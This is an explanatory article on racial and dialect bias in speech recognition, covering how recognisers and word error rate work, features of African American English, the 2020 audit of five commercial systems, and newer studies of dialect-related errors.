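# Racial and Dialect Bias in Speech Recognition, and Why Gender Benchmarks Are Not Enough

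## How speech recognition is scored, and what race, dialect and accent mean here

Speech recognition software turns spoken words into text. People use it to dictate messages, caption videos and talk to voice assistants, and now also in settings where mistakes are more serious. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, describes doctors who dictate clinical notes to it and employers who use it to transcribe job interviews that a computer then scores.

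Speech recognition software makes more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others, and in the United States its error rates differ by race. A common fairness check compares women with men, but a system can do equally well for both and still fail many speakers of one dialect. Judging the evidence requires some knowledge of how the software works and how researchers count its mistakes.

### From sound to text

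A recogniser first cuts the recording into short, overlapping slices. In Whisper, a widely used system from OpenAI, each slice covers 25 milliseconds and a new one begins every 10 milliseconds, so half a minute of speech becomes 3,000 slices. For each slice, the software measures the energy of the sound in 128 frequency bands, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. The later stages of recognition use these measurements.

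For decades engineers split the rest of the job in two. The acoustic model estimates how well the sound fits a given string of words. The language model leaves the sound aside and estimates how likely that string of words is in the first place. A search procedure then looks for the sentence with the highest combined score. Maas (2025), in *Speech Recognition Introduction*, a Stanford lecture, derives the rule from Bayes' theorem. Writing O for the sound and W for a candidate sentence, the system picks

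the W that maximises P(O | W) × P(W)

where the acoustic model supplies the first term and the language model supplies the second. A pronunciation dictionary connects the two by listing the speech sounds that make up each word.

Suppose someone says "I passed the test" and leaves off the final t. The result sounds more like the name "Tess" than "test", so the acoustic model might give "Tess" a score of 0.6 and "test" only 0.3. But "passed the test" is a much more common phrase than "passed the Tess", so the language model might give "test" 0.02 and "Tess" 0.001. The recognizer multiplies the two models' scores, and "test" wins by 0.006 to 0.0006. (These numbers are invented.) This works because the language model gives a high probability to the words the speaker actually used. If the speaker's grammar differs from the text that trained the model, the same multiplication can favor the wrong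 words.

Neural networks first replaced the separate parts of speech recognizers and later removed the division between them. In *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) describe the newer kind of system as a single network trained as a whole, usually on recordings paired with transcripts, with no necessary boundary between an acoustic model and a language model. They report that deep learning more than halved error rates compared with earlier methods.

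Whisper belongs to this newer kind. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the slices of sound into a more abstract set of numbers. The other half, the decoder, produces the text a piece at a time, and each piece depends on both the sound and the text so far. Because it uses the text so far, the decoder is also a language model, although nobody built one separately. OpenAI trained the second version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech.

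Another neural design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), has no decoder. The network picks one letter, or a blank, for every slice of sound, and a rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that d-d-i-n-n-blank-n-e-r becomes "dinner". A CTC network makes each pick independently of the others, so it does not learn a language model, and engineers often add one.

Many of the newest systems deliberately bring back the language model by joining an acoustic encoder to a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, which has already been trained on enormous amounts of text. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) attributes recent gains in accuracy to this combination, though IBM's own CTC model, which has no large language model, came within 0.7% of the most accurate system on a public leaderboard in September 2026. *Open ASR Leaderboard*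 (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2026, six of the ten most accurate systems for short English recordings used a large language model as the decoder. The old distinction is still useful because a recogniser can misjudge either the sounds or which words are likely, even when a single network handles both.

### Word error rate

To score a recogniser, researchers need a reference transcript, a human's written record of what the speaker said. They line up the machine's text against it and count the fewest changes that would turn one into the other. A substitution (S) is a wrong word, a deletion (D) is a spoken word that the machine left out, and an insertion (I) is a word that the machine added. With N as the number of words in the reference transcript,

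WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate (WER) is the number of words a system inserts, substitutes or deletes, divided by the number of words spoken, so lower is better. If a speaker says "call my sister and tell her the bus is late" and the system returns "call up my sister and tell her a bus late", it has inserted "up", substituted "a" for "the" and deleted "is". That is three errors in ten spoken words, a WER of 30%.

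| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | call | – | my | sister | and | tell | her | the | bus | is | late |
| Machine | call | up | my | sister | and | tell | her | a | bus | – | late |
| Error | | I | | | | | | S | | D | |

The speaker said ten words. The machine added "up", replaced "the" with "a" and dropped "is", which makes three errors and a word error rate of 3/10, or 30%.

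Real error rates can be much higher. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a telephone call in which the speaker mentioned having left a portable phone upstairs, and the system's transcript included "portable form of stores". The transcript of the speaker's 13 words had six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, a word error rate of 76.9%.

The word error rate can also pass 100%, because insertions, unlike substitutions and deletions, can outnumber the words spoken. If a speaker says only "yes" and the machine writes "yes I guess so", there are three insertions against one spoken word, and the rate is 300%. Because insertions count as errors, subtracting the word error rate from 100 does not give the percentage of words the machine got right.

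This formula gives every word equal weight, so dropping "the" adds as much to the error rate as dropping "not". Researchers disagree about this equal weighting and about how the reference transcript should treat dialect speech.

A word error rate also means little unless the reader knows what kind of recordings were tested. Jurafsky and Martin give rough figures for the best systems of 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clearly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. People reading aloud are easier to recognise because they speak more slowly and clearly than people in conversation. Speech is also easier to recognise when the room is quiet and when the speaker uses a dialect that the system trained on.

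### Race, ethnicity, dialect and accent

Race and ethnicity are social categories. The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets the categories for federal statistics, calls them "socio-political constructs" in *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) and says it does not attempt to define race biologically or genetically. Ethnicity usually refers to shared ancestry, culture or national origin, but the line between it and race depends partly on who wrote the form and when. Federal forms long asked about Hispanic or Latino origin separately from race, while the revised standard combines the two in one question. The deadline for adopting it is March 2029, according to the Census Bureau's *Updates to Race/Ethnicity Standards for Our Nation*.

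An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. *AccentDB* (2020), a paper on a collection of accented English recordings, points out that everyone who speaks has one. People tend to notice only the accents that differ from the one their society treats as standard. A dialect has its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Someone from Glasgow can read a newspaper aloud in a Scottish accent without using any Scots dialect.

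*Accented Speech Recognition* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that speech recognition researchers use "accent" and "dialect" interchangeably, so a paper on "accent" may well include differences of grammar. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) offers "language variety" as a more neutral term that covers accents, dialects and whole languages. The boundary between a dialect and a language is mostly political. Swedish and Norwegian count as separate languages even though their speakers generally understand each other, while Chinese counts as one language even though speakers of different kinds may not understand each other at all.

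A recogniser works from sound alone, with no label for the speaker's race. Race still matters because people of different races in the United States speak differently, on average. The people someone grows up with, goes to school with and works with shape how they talk, and those circles still differ by race. Engineers cannot simply remove the speaker's background from the recording. Lin and colleagues point out that a programmer can delete a word that reveals someone's gender from text, whereas speech carries the words, the accent and the speaker's identity in the same sound wave.

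Race is therefore a rough stand-in for how someone speaks. Some Black Americans speak only Mainstream US English, the variety that schools, broadcasters and most test recordings treat as standard. Some white Southerners use pronunciations and grammar that are also common among Black speakers. If a system makes more errors for Black speakers, dialect is a plausible reason, but so is any other difference between the groups in the test, including microphone quality.

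### African American English

African American English is the variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. Researchers also call it African American Vernacular English or African American Language, and older writing uses "Ebonics". It grew out of contact among enslaved Africans and their descendants, speakers of British dialects and, in some places, creole speakers. It varies by region but has a common core, which *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) traces across cities such as Atlanta, Philadelphia and New York, as well as the Mississippi Delta.

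Many people have taken African American English for careless or broken English. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, recognised it as the language of many of its Black students, and the public reaction was overwhelmingly hostile. Linguists took the other side, and the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The evidence is in its rules, which are stricter than an outsider might guess.

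Speakers who drop final consonants follow a rule. They may say "tes'" for "test" and "han'" for "hand", but they don't say "pan'" for "pant". The linguist John Rickford explains in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* that the last consonant can be dropped only if it matches the one before it in voicing, meaning that the vocal cords vibrate for both or for neither. The cords vibrate for both n and d, and for neither s nor t, but in "pant" they vibrate for the n and stop for the t. If speakers dropped consonants out of laziness, they would drop that t too.

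Mojarad and Tang add that speakers drop the final consonant more often when the next word begins with a consonant than with a vowel. Speakers also drop it more often in a word like "wind" than in one like "guessed", where the final sound marks the past tense. Speakers of other kinds of English, including Mainstream US English, also drop these consonants, but at different rates.

The grammar of African American English allows a speaker to leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy" or "They walking too fast". Linguists call this the null copula. It applies only in the present tense, so "was" and "were" stay, and only where Mainstream US English would allow a contraction. "She is happy" can become "She's happy", so "She happy" is possible. Speakers of African American English do not say "I know how happy she", just as nobody says "I know how happy she's".

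Some forms express distinctions that Mainstream US English needs an extra word for. "He runnin" means he is running now, while "He be runnin" means he usually runs or is often running. A stressed "bin" means that something began long ago and is still going on. Rickford gave 25 Black and 25 white Americans the sentence "She bin married" and asked whether the woman was still married. Twenty-three of the Black listeners correctly said yes, compared with 8 of the white listeners. The sample is small, but the large difference shows how easily outsiders can misread a form that insiders find clear.

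Few people, if any, use all these features all the time. Rickford finds them more often among working-class speakers than middle-class ones, among teenagers than the middle-aged, and in street conversation than in sermons, so the same person can sound quite different in two recordings.

These features cause two kinds of difficulty for a recogniser. "Tes'" changes how a word sounds, so the difficulty starts with matching sound to words. "She happy" is a word sequence that is rare in standard written English, so a language model trained mostly on such text gives it a low probability.

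### What a benchmark does

A benchmark is a fixed set of recordings, with reference transcripts and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. Every system transcribes the same recordings, so differences in scores reflect the systems rather than the difficulty of the recordings. One example is the Open ASR Leaderboard, which covered 86 systems and 12 datasets as of 27 March 2026. Before scoring, its software removes punctuation, capitalization and fillers such as "um", and writes numbers consistently, so that no system loses points over style. It then ranks the systems by their average word error rate. The best average on short English recordings was 5.42%.

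An average error rate doesn't show whose speech produced the errors, so a fairness benchmark adds information about each speaker and calculates a separate rate for each group. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) also combines a system's accuracy and its evenness across groups into one score. There is no settled method yet. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) find that studies are inconsistent in how they reach conclusions about unequal performance, and they recommend breaking results down by as many speaker characteristics as the data allow.

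The simplest version is a gender benchmark, in which researchers divide the number of errors the system makes on women's speech by the number of words the women spoke, do the same for men, and subtract one rate from the other. If the women's rate were 8% and the men's 6%, the gap would be 2 percentage points. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) uses this comparison to see how the gap changes when researchers train Whisper on different proportions of women and men. The women and men may speak any mixture of dialects, but the benchmark combines each group's speakers into one rate.

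## The 2020 audit of five commercial systems

*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) found that the captions made more errors for women than for men, and more for Scots than for Americans or New Zealanders. The 80 speakers came from "accent tag" videos, in which people say where they come from and read out words such as "pecan" and "caramel". Tatman left race out because the speakers had not stated theirs and she did not want to guess. *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) compared speakers by race and across four American dialects. YouTube's error rates differed reliably by race and by dialect, and white speakers had the lowest average. Bing's rates also differed, but by too little to rule out chance. Neither system had a reliable gender gap in this study.

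*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. Unlike single words read aloud, conversation gives a language model context to work with. Later papers on the subject routinely start from these results. The researchers ran the tests in spring 2019, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*, so the error rates below describe software more than seven years old.

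### How the researchers built the comparison

The Black speakers' recordings came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews that linguists conducted to study how people talk. The audit used interviews from three sites: Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American community in North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, a mid-sized city in New York State. The white speakers' recordings came from a similar project, Voices of California, with interviews from Sacramento and rural Humboldt County. Human experts had transcribed both collections, and the audit measured the systems' errors against those transcripts.

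The researchers cut snippets of 5 to 50 seconds from each interview, in which only the interviewee spoke and which began and ended at natural pauses. They included only adults and left out interviews with a lot of background noise. After cleaning the transcripts by a common set of rules, they had 4,445 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 4,372 from 51 white speakers.

Age and gender both affect error rates, so differences in age or gender between the groups could be mistaken for a racial gap. To prevent this, the researchers used propensity-score matching. They estimated the probability that each snippet came from a Black speaker, based on the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. They then paired snippets by Black speakers with snippets by white speakers that had almost the same probability, and discarded the rest. This left 2,141 snippets in each group, from 73 Black and 42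 white speakers, for a total of 19.8 hours of speech. The average snippet lasted 17 seconds, the average speaker was 45, and men spoke 44% of the snippets.

The researchers matched the groups well on age and gender separately. Herron and colleagues object that the researchers did not consider the two in combination. Two groups can each be half men and half over 45 and still differ if the older speakers are mostly men in one group and mostly women in the other. The objection is fair, but such an imbalance would have to be very large to produce gaps of the size the researchers found.

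Four of the companies sold speech recognition as an online service, which the researchers paid to use. For Apple, they built an iPhone app that ran the company's free recogniser. Apple and Amazon did not disclose whether Siri and Alexa used the same software, so the results apply to the transcription services and may or may not apply to the voice assistants.

### Error rates by race, gender and town

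Averaged over the five systems, the word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's was the least accurate, at 45% and 23%, though it may have been at a disadvantage because it transcribed the audio as it came in. Even the most accurate system had a higher error rate for Black speakers than the least accurate system had for white speakers.

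Black men had the highest error rate of all:

| Average word error rate | Men | Women | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black speakers | 41% | 30% | 11 points |
| White speakers | 21% | 17% | 4 points |
| Gap between Black and white speakers | 20 points | 13 points | |

The racial gap was larger than the gender gap. Even the smaller racial gap, 13 points between Black and white women, exceeded the larger gender gap, 11 points between Black men and Black women. Men had the higher error rates, whereas women had fared worse on Tatman's word lists. Koenecke and colleagues cite earlier work in which men were somewhat harder to recognise in conversation, probably because they talk more informally and shorten more of their words.

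The researchers had matched Black speakers to white speakers but had not matched men to women within each race, so they also estimated error rates with regression models that included race, age, gender and snippet length. The gender gap was again much larger among Black speakers.

Average error rates understate how often transcripts were unusable. The researchers averaged the five systems' error rates for each snippet and treated anything above 50% as unusable. By that standard, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets failed, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers', a ratio of about fourteen to one. The ratio between the groups' average error rates was slightly under two to one. The 50% cutoff is a judgment, and a court reporter would set it far lower, but someone dictating a message cares more about how often the transcript is unusable than about the average error rate.

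The gap also varied widely by place. The median error rate per snippet was 38% in Princeville and 31% in Washington. In Rochester it was 20%, close to Sacramento's 18% and Humboldt's 15%. Herron and colleagues take Rochester as evidence that race alone does not explain the gap, and the result is hard to interpret otherwise, because Rochester's speakers were Black and the systems transcribed them about as well as white Californians. There were only 13 of them, however, so the result may partly reflect who happened to be interviewed.

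### Dialect density

To find out why Rochester was different, the researchers measured how much African American English each speaker used. A linguist who knew the variety listened to 150 randomly chosen snippets, 50 from each of the three sites, and counted the dialect's pronunciation and grammar features in each one. Dialect density is that count divided by the number of words.

One snippet from Princeville runs: "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name". The linguist counted five features in it:

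- The speaker dropped the final consonant of "at".
- The "th" at the start of "that" became a sound like "d".
- The "r" after the vowel in "Enterprise" turned into something closer to a vowel.
- "Name" lacked the plural "-s".
- "Done" marked the change as completed, as in "it done changed".

The first three are pronunciation features and the last two are grammatical. The snippet has 13 words, so its dialect density is 5/13, or 0.38, which is high compared with the average of 0.11 over all 150 snippets.

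Two other linguists checked the counting on ten snippets each. Their scores correlated with the first linguist's at 0.92 and 0.74, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly. That is decent agreement for a task that depends on hearing whether someone pronounced a "t", but 20 snippets is a small sample.

Density followed the same order as the error rates across the three towns:

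| Site | Speakers | Recordings | Median word error rate | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 2004, cassette | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 2016, digital | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 2016, digital | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 2014, digital | 18% | not measured |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | 2017, digital | 15% | not measured |

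Individual snippets with a higher dialect density also tended to have higher error rates. Men's snippets had an average density of 0.13, compared with 0.096 for women's, which fits the higher error rate for Black men. This suggests that race predicted errors largely because it predicted a way of speaking that the systems transcribed poorly.

The link between dialect density and error rate is a correlation. Princeville had the densest dialect and also the oldest recordings, on cassette, so either could explain its high error rate. Washington and Rochester are a better comparison because interviewers recorded both digitally in 2016. Washington had nearly twice Rochester's dialect density, and its median error rate was 11 percentage points higher. The researchers warn that each town had too few speakers to show whether these differences are regional or due to chance in who was sampled.

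### Vocabulary and grammar

A typical 2019 speech recogniser could mistranscribe a speaker of African American English for two reasons. Its language model might give too little probability to the speaker's words and grammar, or its acoustic model might match the sounds to the wrong words. The researchers could not inspect the commercial systems' internals, so they tested each possibility indirectly.

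The researchers first checked whether missing vocabulary could explain the 16-point gap, since a recogniser cannot transcribe a word it does not have. To estimate each system's vocabulary, they listed every distinct word in its transcripts, which for Google came to 8,852 words. They then calculated what share of the words people had spoken were on the list. Google's list covered 98.7% of the Black speakers' words and 98.6% of the white speakers' words, and coverage across all five systems was 98 to 99% for both groups. The true vocabularies were certainly larger than these lists, so missing words cannot explain the gap.

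Next came grammar and word order. Here the researchers used perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text. Take a text of N words, x₁ to x_N. For each word after the first, the model gives a probability based on all the words before it. The perplexity is

exp( −[log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log P(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)] / (N − 1) )

which is one divided by the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next word. Suppose a phrase has three words, and the model gives the second a probability of 0.1 and the third a probability of 0.001. The product is 0.0001. Its square root, because there were two predictions, is 0.01, and the perplexity is 100. (The numbers are invented.) It is as if the model had been choosing among 100 equally likely words at each step. Lower is better.

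The companies did not publish their language models, so the researchers used three public ones, Transformer-XL, GPT and GPT-2. If language models were the problem, the Black speakers' transcripts should have had higher perplexity than the white speakers'. Instead, their average perplexity was lower on all three models, at 45 versus 55 for GPT-2, 52 versus 68 for GPT, and 115 versus 153 for Transformer-XL.

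The models did do worse on at least one feature of African American grammar. The researchers compared five phrases in which a speaker had left out "is" or "are" with the same phrases after adding the verb. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". It was 570 for "where they from?" and 20 for "where are they from?" The difference was sometimes small, as with "we able to fight for the cause", which had a perplexity of 54 without the verb and 51 with it.

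The models handle a typical feature badly but still predict the Black speakers' words better overall. The researchers think vocabulary is at least part of the reason, because text with fewer different words is easier to predict. Each group spoke about 100,000 words, but the Black speakers used 5,651 different words and the white speakers 6,280.

Grammatical features were also rare. The 150 coded snippets averaged 47 words, with 3.5 pronunciation features and only 0.5 grammatical ones, or about one grammatical feature per hundred words. That is too few to move the average perplexity much, so it could look fine even if language models handled every dropped "is" badly. Mojarad and Tang tested five more recent systems on CORAAL and found that a dropped "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the utterance in all of them. They had no white speakers to compare, so they could not say how much of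 the racial gap this explains.

A rough calculation suggests that grammar explains little of the gap in 2019. If there was one grammatical feature per hundred words and each caused two errors, grammar would have added about two percentage points to the error rate, and the gap was 16. I think the researchers' conclusion that grammar was not the main cause is stronger than the perplexity averages alone would justify.

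### The same words from different speakers

If the language model was not causing the disparity, the acoustic model probably was. To test this, the researchers looked for identical phrases of at least five words spoken by both a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age. They found 206 such phrases, including "and then a lot of the" and "and my mother was a". Because the words are identical, any difference in errors has to come from the sound.

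| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 16 points |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 11 points |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 10 points |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 6 points |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 6 points |

The researchers describe these error rates as about twice as high for Black speakers, which is right for four of the systems but overstates the gap for Google, where the ratio was about 1.5. They also call the gap "equally large" on identical phrases. This is true of the ratio, but the average gap across the five systems shrank from 16 percentage points on the full snippets to about 10 on the phrases. Grammar and word choice could have accounted for part of the original gap. The gap could also have shrunk only because short, common phrases are easier to transcribe, since the white speakers' error rate fell by nearly half as well.

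The phrase test is the paper's strongest evidence that sound matters, because a gap this large between people saying the same words cannot come from the words. But phrases that Black and white speakers both used word for word will seldom contain grammatical features found mainly in African American English, so the test could not have detected an effect of grammar. It shows that differences in sound were enough to produce a racial gap, and grammar may have added to it.

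"Sound" also includes more than pronunciation. Koenecke and colleagues list rhythm, pitch, syllable stress and vowel length among the possible causes, but their test cannot separate their effects. The test cannot separate the speaker's voice from the microphone and the room either, since the matched phrases came from the same two collections of interviews as the rest of the recordings.

The researchers concluded that the likely underlying cause was that the companies had trained their acoustic models on too little speech by Black Americans. They could not check this because the companies did not publish their training data. Sharad Goel, who oversaw the study, told Stanford News that companies could not be relied on to regulate themselves and that government agencies might have to impose more oversight.

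### Region and recording

Every white speaker in the sample came from California, and every Black speaker came from the eastern United States. Some of the gap might therefore reflect region instead of race. This makes region a possible confounder, which is a difference between the groups that affects the error rate but is not the thing under study.

The researchers give two reasons to think that region did not explain the results. The first is the link between dialect density and errors. This is good evidence about the Black speakers, but the linguist coded only their snippets, so nobody knows how white speakers from rural North Carolina would have scored. As the first section noted, some white Southerners share features of pronunciation and grammar with African American English. The second reason is that Sacramento, a state capital, and rural Humboldt had similar error rates, but two places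 in one state are weak evidence about regional speech in the whole country.

The audit team asked for future work on Black and white speakers from the same region, and *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) used recordings from the Pacific Northwest.

The other weakness was that the sites used different recording equipment. Interviewers recorded the Princeville speakers on cassette in 2004, and the tapes were digitised later, while the other four sites used digital equipment between 2014 and 2017. Koenecke and colleagues thought this unlikely to affect their main results. The medians by town partly support them, because Washington's median error rate was 13 points above Sacramento's even though both sites recorded digitally. So the gap does not depend on Princeville, but it might still depend on how the two projects made their recordings, a question that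 later researchers reopened.

The human transcribers marked some speech as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL snippets and 11% of the Californian ones. The difference could mean that the CORAAL recordings were somewhat less clear or that the transcribers found the speech harder to follow. When the researchers removed the snippets with questionable passages, the results were nearly identical.

### Newer systems

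Amazon's transcription service showed a similar gap among patients receiving care at home. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a research review, describes a study by Zolnoori and colleagues in which the service's median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients.

In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison of how newer systems handle the speech of Black and white Americans. They ran nine freely downloadable models on Fair-Speech, about 26,000 short recordings of US speakers that Meta published to measure gaps between groups. By their account, the speakers all read the same prompted sentences, so the test resembles a much larger version of the 206 matched phrases.

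Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine models. In eight of the nine, the gap between Black and white speakers was too large to be explained by the choice of recordings. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which joins an audio encoder to a large language model, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Both rates are far below those of 2019, but read prompts are much easier to transcribe than interviews, so we cannot use the two tests to measure how much the technology improved. The gap of under 6 points is smaller than in the 2020 audit, but the ratio of three to one is larger than any in that audit.

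The exception was Whisper large-v3, which had error rates of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, a difference within the margin of error. The gap was small because Whisper's error rate for white speakers was more than three times Qwen3's. This near-equality didn't benefit Black speakers, who would have had fewer errors with Qwen3.

Results on the same recordings also depend heavily on how engineers build a system. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, connected the encoder of an older Whisper model to a language model and trained only the link between them, on about 100 hours of English. This research system had an error rate of 27.2% for Black speakers and 20.6% for white speakers on Fair-Speech.

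In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobooks, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training examples. The error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.7 percentage points among the six versions. A gap measured on one released model may therefore be several points larger or smaller than it would be after another run of the same training. Black speakers were still the worst-served group at all five audio compression settings the researchers tried.

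## Which features of speech the systems mishear

The matched phrases in the 2020 audit showed that sound alone could produce a racial gap, but not which sounds the systems got wrong. To attribute an error to a particular feature, researchers need to know where in a recording the speaker used it. They also need similar speech without the feature for comparison, because recognisers make many mistakes even on speech with no dialect features.

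### Vowels and consonants in the Pacific Northwest

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, from October 2025, avoids the differences in region and recording that complicated the 2020 audit. Its 16 speakers were long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, and one project recorded them all. The researchers picked two men and two women from each of four groups: African American, Caucasian, ChicanX (people of Mexican descent) and Yakama (a Native American people of Washington State). The speakers read single words in a fixed frame, "write ___ today", so their grammar and word choice could not differ. In 2022 the researchers ran about four hours of these recordings through four commercial systems.

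| Word error rate | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Caucasian | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| ChicanX | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

The paper says the Caucasian speakers had the lowest error rates on every system, but IBM's rate was the same for them as for the African American speakers. Each group had only four people, so one person who is hard to transcribe can move a group's rate by several points, and the order of the other three groups means little.

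To test whether pronunciation caused the errors, the researchers devised a phonetic error rate, which counts wrong sounds instead of wrong words. If a speaker says "caught" with a different vowel from "cot", as many Americans do, and the system writes "cot", the measure counts the vowel as an error.

1. A linguist writes down the sounds the speaker made: k, aw, t.
2. The researchers look up the system's word, "cot", in a pronunciation dictionary: k, ah, t.
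3. Software lines up the two strings and counts the differences. One sound in three is wrong, so the phonetic error rate is 33%. The word error rate for the same word is 100%.

Many speakers of African American English, and many white Southerners, pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. If one of them says "pen" and the system writes "pin", the linguist's transcription and the dictionary entry for "pin" are both p, i, n, so the phonetic error rate is zero even though the word is wrong. The paper's worked example counts one wrong sound, which is correct only if you compare "pin" with the standard pronunciation of "pen" and ignore what the speaker said. Following the steps as written gives the more interesting answer, zero. The system matched the sounds correctly but chose the wrong word because, for this speaker, those sounds can also mean "pen".

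The phonetic error rates were 42% to 54% lower than the word error rates, depending on the system. They would be lower for any speaker, because counting errors by sound gives partial credit for near misses, as the researchers point out. The gap therefore doesn't confirm that acoustic modelling is the main source of bias, although they conclude that it does.

The researchers then counted errors on words where a linguist had marked a dialect pronunciation. Apple's system made four errors on words that African American speakers said with the "pin"/"pen" pronunciation, and one on a word a Caucasian speaker said that way. This is the right kind of evidence, but there is too little of it to support the paper's claim that vowel differences drive the failures. Only 13 of the system's 1,854 errors on African American speakers, under 1%, overlapped with any of the three pronunciations counted ("pin"/"pen",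 "cot"/"caught" and dropped final consonants).

The researchers also checked 200 errors by listening to the recordings and looking at spectrograms, which show how a sound's energy spreads across frequencies. In about 85% of the errors they had attributed to pronunciation, the speaker had used the pronunciation they identified. That doesn't prove the pronunciation caused the error, since a system might have missed "next" in a noisy or rushed recording even if the speaker had pronounced the t.

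### Dropped final consonants

Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, measured the effect of dropped consonants on wav2vec 2.0, a neural recogniser from Meta. They used 34 hours of interviews with Black residents of Washington, DC, from 1968 and 1969. Alignment software compared each recorded word with a full and a shortened pronunciation, such as "test" and "tes'", and chose the closer one. Shortened forms, including "-in'" for "-ing", were associated with a word error rate 2 to 4 percentage points higher.

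Systems may mishear shortened words partly because more words sound like them. "Tes'" (for "test") is one sound away from 21 English words, including "guess" and "ten". Without a language model, 7.9% of the system's wrong words were similar-sounding words of this kind. Adding a language model cut the share to 3.3%, but that probably overstates the benefit because the model had been trained on transcripts of the same interviews.

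In November 2026, Mojarad and Tang extended the test to five systems and about 10,000 utterances from 223 speakers across eight sets of CORAAL interviews. When the speaker pronounced the final consonant, the odds that the system got that word exactly right were 1.2 times higher for Whisper and 2.2 times higher for an older design. The error rate for the whole utterance changed little. The largest increase was 3.2 points, and in four of the five systems the effect disappeared once the researchers counted each utterance only once. Some of wav2vec 2.0's errors may be accurate records of pronunciation, because it often seems to write "tes" when the speaker said "tes'".

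Dropped consonants are very common, so small penalties may add up. The earlier paper cites a study by Wassink and colleagues, also of Pacific Northwest speakers, in which pronunciation features accounted for as much as 20% of errors, leaving most unexplained.

### Southern vowels in Appalachia

If recognisers struggle with unfamiliar vowels, they should also struggle with white speakers who use them. *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Lai, van Hell and Lipski, 2025) compared people from eastern Tennessee with people from central Pennsylvania. Both groups read aloud a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and the Rainbow Passage, a standard text for speech research.

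The Tennessee readers spoke with the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of changes in which several vowels move together. "Ride" sounds like "rahd", for instance, and in parts of Appalachia "right" also sounds like "raht". Linguists associate the shift mainly with white Southerners. Because everyone read the same texts, the researchers knew which vowel belonged in each word. They compared it with the vowel the system had recognised and checked whether each mismatch fit one of the shift's known changes.

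DARLA, a research tool from Dartmouth College, made more vowel errors on the Tennessee speech, and 50.2% of those errors matched the shift. This is a much stronger link than in the Pacific Northwest study, where only a handful of errors matched. The matching errors are the kind the shift would produce, but DARLA might have gotten some of those vowels wrong anyway.

The study grouped people by where they lived, not by race. Even so, its result suggests that dialect errors do not affect only Black speakers, and it gives more reason to question the 2020 audit's all-Californian white sample.

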